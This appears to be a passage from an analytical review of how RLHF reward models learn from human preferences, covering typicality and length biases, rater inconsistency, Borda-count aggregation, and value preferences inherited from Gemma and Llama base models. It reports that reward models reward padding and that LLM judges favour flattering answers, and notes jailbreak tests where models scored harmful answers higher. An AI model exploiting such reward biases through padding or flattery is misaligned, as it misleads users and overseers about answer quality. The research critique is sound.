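Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the response $y$ serves the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a language model without preference training assigns to $y$, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Such a model has learned to predict ordinary text, so a high probability indicates familiar wording. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful responses.

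Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07. Read as a weight in the Bradley–Terry formula, 0.57 means that if the words of one response are on average 1.5 times as probable as those of the other, people should prefer it about 56% of the time. This advantage is small in one comparison, but it applies to every pair in which typicality differs.

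Two equally correct responses may not be equally useful. One may be clumsy, incomplete or hard to follow, and these flaws would also tend to make its wording less probable. Raters who choose the more typical response may therefore often be avoiding bad writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of language-model judges, cites earlier findings that support this explanation. When a model samples less probable words, its text becomes more incoherent and only slightly more novel, and quality falls at both extremes of probability. A stricter test would compare responses that also have equal ratings for coherence and completeness. The HelpSteer result establishes that typical wording predicts preference beyond what correctness explains, but how much of that is bias remains uncertain.

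### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether some raters' answers express a preference at all. They found the self-contradictions described earlier by searching PRISM for occasions when the same person scored nearly identical exchanges. On 136 of the 683 occasions, about a fifth, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

PluriHarms examined how wording affects judgements of harm, using three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 71% of cases, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Because there were only three pairs, these percentages could easily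 change with other prompts. The scores are also for prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about how people choose between responses.

The finding that removing inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority harm verdicts uses a different measure of consistency. Raters in PluriHarms rarely see the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with a random selection of that person's scores. Someone whose scores vary a lot within a theme counts as inconsistent. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity, so a careful rater who gives mild questions about self-harm a low score and dangerous ones a high score will look less consistent than someone who scores the whole theme at 90.

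This could partly explain why the more consistent raters also gave higher harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues take that link as a sign that unstable judgements are more permissive. The link could also arise because people who treat a whole theme as dangerous are both stricter and, by this measure, more consistent.

A simulation in the paper's appendix repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half took part and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, so that figure is best treated as approximate. The simulation still shows that a developer's choice of which raters to keep can change a five-person panel's verdict. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is still an open question whether filtering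 raters produces a better reward model.

### Whether choices are a better guide than guidelines

A defender of preference data can accept most of these measurements and still deny that anything has gone wrong. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) explains that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences emerge when people face real trade-offs. The developer's guidelines are also stated preferences, written before the developer saw the responses. If people say they value depth but keep choosing the bulleted list, perhaps the guidelines are wrong about what helps them.

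Lists are a good case for this view. People can see the formatting and know whether it helps them read, and some say so when asked. A developer whose guidelines called for flowing prose would have reason to reconsider them, while leaving room for the minority who want paragraphs.

Raters' choices are a poor defence of the preference for assertive wording, because a choice reveals what someone wants only if they know what they are choosing. The crowdworkers who missed errors in confident responses had been trying to find them. Their choices show that they like responses that seem accurate, and most would presumably change their minds if someone pointed out the mistake. Health advice raises a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that an assistant could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment, at the expense of what helps them over time.

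Even an informed choice doesn't reveal the reason behind it. The sustainability result shows that an observer can go badly wrong by inferring a value directly from a pattern of choices. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that the effect of style is hard to separate from genuine preference when users ask whatever they like. It adds that people may favour a model because it answers faster, a reason unrelated to the text that the reward model will see.

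Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that, since the 1970s, experiments have found that people may choose A over B directly and yet score B higher when they rate the two separately. In such cases, neither result is obviously the true preference. They concede that inconsistency can still be informative. If someone picks A in 75% of settings, that is a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. This holds when the other 25% reflects legitimate considerations, such as wanting brevity on a busy day, but not when the choice depends on which response came first.

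Votes against refusals are a different case, because these voters probably do know what they want. But a refusal may protect someone other than the voter, who has no say in the vote. So although the votes are good evidence of what the site's users want, they are poor evidence of what a chatbot should do for them.

Replacing human raters with language models doesn't settle which standard to use. *DSArena* (2026) compared users' votes on AI agents for data science with the choices of three LLM judges on the same 500 pairs. Users gave more weight to visual clarity and presentation, while the judges gave more to statistical justification. The resulting rankings of the agents agreed only loosely. A developer might think the judges' choices are closer to the stated values of good data analysis, but a user who has to explain a chart to colleagues has good reason to care about its clarity.

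Even perfectly informed raters who choose familiar wording can't express a liking for variety across conversations, because each sees only one pair of responses. Someone who asks for a joke about coffee may sincerely prefer the more conventional of two jokes, and so may the next thousand people, without any of them choosing to hear the same joke every time. In Movva and colleagues' terms, a liking for variety across conversations is not a measurable preference in this kind of data.

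## How a reward model learns style in place of quality

Premise 3 of the argument for trusting reward models holds that a reward model learns the reasons for raters' choices and not something that merely accompanies them. This can fail even when the raters are perfect. Suppose they always choose the more complete of two answers, and the more complete answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. Now train a reward model that can see only which answer is longer. Its average loss is lowest when the predicted chance that the longer answer wins matches how often it does win:

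$$\sigma(d) = 0.8, \qquad d = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

This reward model agrees with the raters on 80% of pairs, and its average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. But adding three sentences of filler to an answer raises its score by 1.39, so the model predicts that 80% of raters will prefer the padded version. A rater comparing the two would have no reason to choose the padded version and would probably reject it.

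A real reward model reads the whole text, so it can also learn something about completeness. Length still helps it unless it judges completeness perfectly. Suppose it correctly identifies the more complete answer in 75% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to length. The best scoring rule then adds ln 3, about 1.10, for the answer that seems more complete and still adds 1.39 for the longer one. When the two disagree, the longer answer scores 0.29 higher. Completeness outweighs length only once the model can recognise it in more than 80% of pairs. We should therefore expect reward models to rely on style most where quality is hard to recognise.

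### Tests with rewritten answers

To test whether real reward models do this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each answer into a counterfactual pair. The first rewrite strengthened one feature, such as length, and the second removed that feature from the first. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, because rewriting leaves traces that both versions then share.

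The researchers used 100 questions for each of five features. The questions for length, list formatting and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The researchers generated questions that express an opinion for flattery, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and mostly used research questions about language processing for vagueness. Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs of answers. The human judges could also call a tie.

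Across all five features, the reward models' choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was lowest for lists, at about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, it was above the 50% expected from random choice.

The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people chose it in 20.9%, so the models showed almost no preference either way, although most readers disliked jargon.

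Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. With about 100 pairs per feature, a percentage can easily be off by ten points. Three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs, and they knew what they were testing for. The paper's printed prompt for removing list formatting is actually an instruction to remove flattery. This may be a copying error, but if the researchers used the prompt as printed, the figure for lists means little.

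The human majorities are also unreliable for length and flattery. The paper's agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs. Three judges choosing at random between two responses would agree 25% of the time, although the option to call a tie lowers that baseline. Miscalibration therefore overstates the reward models' errors on these features. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% for length is more reliable because it averages over all the pairs.

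The reward models favored the flattering version no more than people did, but three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old) chose it in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing one of these reward models with one of these judges would probably have made flattery worse.

### Who labelled the training data

All four reward models learned from the same dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues searched it for the source of their tastes. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the rate was 54.4%. On their own, these rates would justify reward gaps of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon.

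Human annotators didn't make most of these choices, although the paper says they did. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the dataset was assembled from public sources and lists people as the annotators of 13,930 of its 81,973 pairs, or 17%. Even that is too high, because about half of those pairs come from the training portion of a safety dataset in which GPT-4 labelled the prompts and responses, according to *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). People checked a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95% of them, depending on the question. Skywork's developers then turned the labels into preferences with a rule that favours a refusal if the prompt is harmful and an answer otherwise.

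| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule applied to GPT-4's labels |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, an earlier reward model |

So people judged the responses in only about 9% of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' models used a version that leaves out roughly 5,000 of the Magpie pairs, which barely changes the share.

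*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) explains that ArmoRM itself learned 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from eight other datasets. ArmoRM scored five responses to each Magpie prompt, and the highest-scoring became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Skywork's developers noticed that it often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models. They suspected a bias and lowered the smaller model's scores by hand. This affected which pairs entered the dataset but not which response was chosen within a pair.

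The subject matter could add to the problem. Half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled are mathematics problems, where a long, step-by-step answer may well be more likely to be right. A reward model that learned to favour length from these problems could also favour it in answers to a question about exercise, where a longer answer isn't more likely to be right. Nobody has tested whether this explains the taste for length.

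The gap between these reward models and human readers is real, but it isn't clear evidence against premise 3, because the models may have learned ArmoRM's choices faithfully. In that case, the fault is in the labels. The gap does show that superficial tastes can persist even when a dataset contains thousands of pairs meant to discourage them, which is the purpose of OffsetBias. Liu and colleagues report that the later Skywork-Reward-V2 models do well on benchmarks that test resistance to style bias, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test those models.

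### What reward models memorise

A better test of premise 3 trains a reward model on choices that people really made, then checks it against choices from the same kind of people. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, did this with PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset they trained 25 copies of a reward model with 1 billion parameters. Each person's conversations were in the training data of 20 copies and absent from the other five. For any pair, they could then compute

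$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out}),$$

where each term is the average probability that the copies give to the response the person chose. If the copies that trained on a pair give the right choice 90% and the others give it 85%, they didn't need to memorise it, because a general rule covers it. If the figures are 90% and 30%, the general rule gives the wrong answer and the copies learned this pair as an exception.

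The researchers described every pair by dozens of features and used a small network to find which were associated with memorisation. Much as in the worked example, the reward models predicted people's choices on held-out pairs well when people had chosen the longer or more complex response, and badly when they had chosen the simpler one. In PRISM, when the models got a pair right only after training on it, the preferred response was typically very brief, sometimes a single word. The models also favoured responses that complied, and had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal.

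Memorised exceptions help little during reinforcement learning. The policy generates new responses, so the exceptions rarely apply and the reward model scores the responses with its general rule.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward models were not given the names of the 21 language models but could apparently distinguish them by style. Their average rewards ranked the language models much as people did (a rank correlation above 0.8). The reward models often misjudged held-out pairs in which the losing response came from a language model that people usually liked.

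The style of a usually good author is a reasonable guide to quality, as length is, but a reward model that relies on it scores bad answers in that style too highly. Relying on style also inflates a reward model's test results when the test responses come from the same models as the training responses. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out entire response models or groups of users for testing.

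I find two of their other conclusions less convincing. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom joined in a second wave of recruitment. The paper concludes that the models memorised this trait. But we would see the same result if that group's choices were harder to predict or differed from the majority's, and a reward model can memorise unpredictable labels without learning anything about who gave them.

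Verhoeven and colleagues also conclude that reward models memorise the wrong pairs. They argue that a good reward model would memorise only close calls, but training raised the probability of the right choice most where people had a strong preference. In PRISM, the training objective included preference strength, which probably produced part of this effect. Community Alignment showed the same pattern without that term, with preference strength estimated from other people's choices.

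The Bradley–Terry loss is a suspected cause of this kind of memorisation, because it can keep falling as the score gap on an easy pair grows. But the loss already gives less weight to pairs that the model gets right, and alternatives haven't obviously helped. When Skywork's developers tried a loss that puts extra emphasis on hard pairs, the reward model scored 93.6 on RewardBench, compared with 93.8 for the Bradley–Terry loss. RewardBench wasn't designed to detect this memorisation, so it's still unclear whether changing the loss would reduce it.

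The study trained small reward models for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one. By the end, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The extra training exaggerates how much the models memorised, but it doesn't so easily explain their reliance on length, which appears on pairs they had never seen. A smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but reward models as large as those used by major developers could behave differently. The findings are also associations, so they don't prove that length itself caused the scores.

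### Labels that a reward model resists

A reward model can also fail to reproduce human choices in its own training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project before and after it trained on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. The model gave the higher score to the response people had chosen in 57% of pairs before this training and 74% after, so it still contradicted the label in 26%. In 8% of all pairs, its scores matched the label before training but not after.

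Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 mark whether each response was helpful and whether it was harmless, then worked out which response GPT-4 favoured.

| What happened to the pair | Share of pairs | How often GPT-4 agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the label before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Came to agree | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed before and after | 18% | 34% |
| Stopped agreeing | 8% | 47% |

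When the reward model kept disagreeing with a label, GPT-4 usually disagreed with it too. One explanation is that those labels were mistakes, and the reward model had learned the raters' general standard well enough to contradict them. Another is that the two language models share a standard of helpfulness that the raters didn't have. The study can't establish which explanation is correct. GPT-4 found no difference on either quality in 73% of pairs, and the researchers couldn't tell the responses apart in many of the pairs they read, which makes careless or arbitrary labels quite likely.

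A 26% rate of disagreement with the labels isn't necessarily a problem, because raters also disagree with each other. If raters would split 73 to 27 on every pair, a perfect reward model would contradict 27% of the labels, and a model that matched every label would have memorised the noise in them.

The same study has the best evidence here for premise 3. Revel and colleagues estimated how much each feature added to the reward when the others stayed the same. Before training on the human labels in HH-RLHF, a harmless response scored 0.85 lower than a harmful one, and afterwards it scored 2.09 higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The human labels therefore moved this reward model towards what the developers wanted, although it still rewarded eloquence.

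They also rewrote 1% of the pairs to change the tone and keep the meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the text sounded had a clear effect. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong response rose by 13%. The effect is small, and the reward model had only 435 million parameters, but the raters' reasons for their choices hadn't changed.

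### One score for raters who disagree

When raters want different things, there may be no single right answer for the reward model to learn, but its single score still has to combine their preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how it does so. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

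Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the mention a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, while it is worth +10 to each of the other 20%. On average, the mention is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 per user. But the answer that includes it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 lower than the one without it. This happens because the labels record which answer each person preferred but not how much the difference mattered to them.

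With only two possible answers, the majority decides. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ beats } b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers. The ranking can differ from what the majority wants. Suppose 60% of raters like a list best, then short prose, then long prose. The other 40% like short prose best, then long prose, then the list.

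| Answer | Against the list | Against short prose | Against long prose | Average over the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short prose | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long prose | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives short prose the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the list to short prose. If the developer removes long prose from the data, the model scores the list highest. The style a reward model favours can therefore depend on which other responses the developer collected, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

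Raters can exploit this. If the 60% who like lists pretended to prefer long prose to short, short prose would drop to an average of 40% and the list would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward such misreporting. This seems unlikely with paid crowdworkers, who rarely know what the other responses are, but more likely on a public voting site.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between all pairs of answers at equal rates, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real datasets often have one pair per prompt, and the network generalises to fill in the rest, so the theorem is best read as describing the direction in which training pushes the reward model. The Borda count isn't always harmful. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value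 to raters, as one would hope. When it does discount intense preferences, the effect can be good, because a small group with extreme wishes shouldn't always get its way. No method that uses only comparisons can recover average value in every case.

HH-RLHF shows the effect in real data. One group of its labels rewards helpfulness and another rewards harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each group and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels. The combined model did so 25.1% of the time, a compromise that neither set of raters had asked for.

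### Whose opinions score highest

A single score meant to represent everyone will probably reflect some groups' views more than others'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on questions from US opinion surveys. For each question, Elle used the models to score every answer option, converted the scores to percentages, and measured how close these were to the answers of 60 demographic groups.

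How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, PRISM, the best scored 0.93 and the worst 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. But the order in which models matched different groups was largely similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and people with more extreme political views and some religious groups less well. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for US citizenship (0.05).

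This is weaker evidence of a shared political outlook than it may seem. A reward model that barely distinguishes the options gives them nearly equal percentages, which will resemble the answers of whichever group is most divided. Several such models would then produce similar rankings without having a shared outlook, and groups with firm views would rank near the bottom. Three of the seven models also come from one project, OpenAssistant, and Elle collected most of the data in 2024. Short survey answers are also an odd input for a reward model, because its training data consists of replies to users.

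The models' scores agreed less on stereotypes. On one test, two of the seven scored the stereotyped sentence above the alternatives more often, while several others showed no clear preference. Elle also tried adding a description to the prompt, such as the sex or age of the person whose view the model should reflect. The description had very little effect, and most models matched the groups better without it, so a developer can't count on a prompt to make a reward model reflect a particular group's preferences.

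None of this shows where the shared pattern comes from. Possible sources include the raters' choices and the language model each reward model is built from.

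## Preferences carried over from the pretrained model

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model partly because it already knows a great deal, and that knowledge carries over. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that on mathematics, reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed ones based on a Llama model ten times the size, in line with Qwen's own strength in the subject.

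A reward model can inherit preferences from the pretrained model it is built on. Training on preference pairs corrects these preferences only where the pairs bear on them, and few comparisons of chatbot answers show whether people value love above freedom. The reward model will still score an answer to that question, and part of the score may come from the pretrained model rather than from the raters or the guidelines.

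### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues looked for such preferences in 2025 with a method called exhaustive token search. A token is a unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word or a fragment of code. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those based on Google's Gemma 2. They then sorted the tokens by score and read the top and bottom of the list. Because this search covers every possible one-token answer, it can find preferences that nobody would think to test for with hand-picked words.

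Two of the ten reward models they tested came from one developer, who had trained both on the same preference data. These were their favourite words, leaving out variants in spelling and capitalisation:

| Position | Gemma-based model | Score | Llama-based model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | love | 4.56 | freedom | 3.36 |
| 2 | felicity | 4.47 | love | 3.25 |
| 3 | sonder | 4.22 | life | 3.20 |
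| 4 | wonder | 4.19 | connection | 2.97 |
| 5 | hope | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |

("Sonder" is a word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.)

The Llama-based model's two highest-scoring tokens, "freedom" and "love", are only 0.11 apart. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that people would choose "freedom" over "love" 53% of the time. In the Gemma-based model, "freedom" isn't among the twenty or so highest-scoring tokens, so it scores at least 0.7 below "love", which predicts that people would choose "love" at least 67% of the time. Both models learned from the same raters' choices, so at least one of these predictions about the raters must be wrong. We can't tell which model is closer to their view, because nobody asked them to compare these words.

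One pair of models is weak evidence, and the wider evidence from 2025 was only suggestive. On its own, the base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. When the researchers also controlled for developer, size and position on the RewardBench leaderboard, leaderboard position explained most of the variation and the base model added little.

Many of the models also gave higher scores to more common English words. After the researchers controlled for how positive a word was, this effect appeared in five of the ten models for "the greatest thing" and in eight for "the worst thing". The models could easily have inherited a preference for common words from being trained to predict text, but the effect could also come from the preference data, since raters may favour familiar wording.

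### Names of identity groups

The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs, words for violent crimes and the word "blacks". The Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code, but its second-lowest-scoring token was "homosexuals".

Any group of people is an odd answer to the question, and "pathologist" was also near the bottom of the Gemma-based list. Two other results make an accident less likely. Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. Of about 7,500 topics, the volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The volunteers weren't a representative sample and could see pictures, but the gap is very large.

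The researchers also used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to find the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens. "Jews" appeared in the results for both the question about the greatest thing ever and the question about the worst. Because the questions are opposites, the low scores suggest that the model is penalising the word itself.

The suspected cause is harmlessness training, not pretraining. Names of minority groups appear often in abusive text, which raters rightly reject, and less often in ordinary responses, so a reward model can learn to penalise the names along with the abuse. Hate-speech detectors have made the same mistake with words such as "Muslim" and "mosque". Christian and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, these low scores are a failure of premise 3, like the taste for length. The raters had a good reason for their choices, but the model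 learned to score a feature that often accompanied that reason.

### Words for agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between Gemma and Llama using a dictionary that psychologists had built and validated for two broad kinds of human concern. These are agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "friends", "family").

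The researchers again tested ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They wrote 54 versions of the prompt by varying the adjective, the phrase after it ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and the request for a single word. In half of the versions they asked for the best thing, and in the other half for the worst. For each prompt and model, they took the median rank of the agency nouns and of the communion nouns.

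When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing, so they weren't simply giving certain words higher scores regardless of the prompt.

The effects were moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43, so the two groups overlapped a lot. If the results follow a bell curve, a random result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

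The difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models is relative, because both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less clear results. On the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care reversed on the question about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so for those concerns the models may just favour certain words regardless of the question.

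These ten models can't show on their own that the base model is responsible. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, so size could explain part of the difference.

### The same difference before preference training

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already exist in the language models they start from. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, with the same reversal when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions showed this pattern, so the difference existed before either company trained its model on preference data.

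The researchers then treated the difference between the two language models as a reward in its own right. The best policy under a KL penalty is the starting model reweighted by the reward, and running that relationship backwards gives the reward that would turn one model into another. If $\pi_1$ is Gemma and $\pi_2$ is Llama, it is

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + k \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)},$$

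where $k$ is a positive constant and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Nobody has to train a reward model to calculate this.

The raw formula has a practical problem. Suppose Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The log ratio is then 6.9, although neither model would ever write the token. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

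$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

with $p$ for Gemma's probability and $q$ for Llama's. The meaningless token now scores almost zero, while a word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 scores 0.44. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The score successfully picked out all ten as the largest changes.

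For "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma models with seven Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The pairings reuse the same ten models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 independent tests would be. The gap generally grew with model size, but larger models may be more certain of one answer, which would also widen it.

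Pretraining also appears to influence language models' cognitive biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two language models with different instruction data and also trained each on the other's data. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same odds are described as survival or as mortality. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

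None of this identifies what in pretraining makes Llama and Gemma differ. They come from different companies, so the cause could be the training text, the proportions of different kinds of text, or the training method.

### How much preference data it takes

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the exhaustive token search on each copy.

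The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". About a third of the way through training, the rankings stabilised, but a gap remained. By then the models had seen roughly 50,000 pairs and were still on their first pass through the data.

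The preference data seems to make the two models more alike, but not necessarily closer to human opinion, because most of the Skywork labels came from ArmoRM, which is itself based on Llama.

Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap. This is hard to reconcile with the Skywork run, where the gap stopped narrowing after about half that number. Each combination of base model and data seems to have been trained only once, so some of the pattern may be chance. The figure of 100,000 is a rough estimate for two small models and two kinds of words.

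That result didn't hold for a third base model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen. The reward model built on it favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the others didn't shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown, and the gap remained after training on the largest set of pairs.

The gap was also large in the GRMs, a family of public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But their training loss included an extra term to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which could easily preserve its preferences as well. The two models that put "love" and "freedom" first in 2025 are GRMs, so the most striking example of inheritance comes from a training method that may favour it.

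The controlled runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might overwrite more of the base model's preferences. The runs are still good evidence that the base model caused the difference, because little else varied.

Developers usually choose a base model for its accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) compared 40 base models and found that the best choice could improve results by up to 14% over the usual Llama model. It also found that about half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench in December 2024 were based on Llama 3, so preferences that those models share may come from Llama. *One Bias After Another* (2026) accounts for this by including reward models that have the same training pipeline but different base models.

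### From one word to ordinary prose

All these measurements concern answers that a chatbot would almost never give. When Christian and colleagues put their question to finished language models in 2025, the most likely first tokens were common ones such as "The" and "A". A one-word answer is also unlike most of a reward model's training data, so the inherited preference may be strongest where there is the least relevant data. That would make it mainly a failure of premise 4, that a reward model still scores unfamiliar responses by the raters' reasons.

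The 2025 search for longer answers found similar themes, including a high-scoring string about "authentic Love". But the strings were barely grammatical, and the search seems to have used only the Gemma-based model, so it can't show whether Gemma and Llama also differ over whole sentences. In a real answer, a few words could have a tiny effect compared with length or completeness.

Neither study trained a policy. The 2026 paper describes its findings as meaningful for the behaviour of the resulting language models, but its evidence consists of the tokens that the reward models score highest. A policy also inherits preferences from its own pretrained model, so the reward model's contribution is hard to isolate.

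Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, followed Qwen and Llama policies through preference training. At intervals, they asked each policy what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used the choices to estimate how it weighed honesty against kindness. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model had a lasting effect that seemed larger than that of the preference data. One of the measures settled at a similar value for all the policies under PPO, where they learned from the same reward model, but not under DPO. The shared reward model may explain the similarity, but the researchers didn't vary it. The policies also chose from eight set phrases, which is far from writing ordinary prose.

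*Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning set a language model's stances on topics such as abortion, and that preference training on two popular datasets hardly changed them. A moderate preference in the reward model might therefore have little effect on a policy's stances.

A small effect could still be hard to notice and correct. *RewardBench 2* found that PPO worked much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different models, so developers have a practical reason to use the same one for both. Any preference the reward model inherited would then match the policy's own, so training would reveal no conflict between them. The KL penalty would also keep the policy near that starting point.

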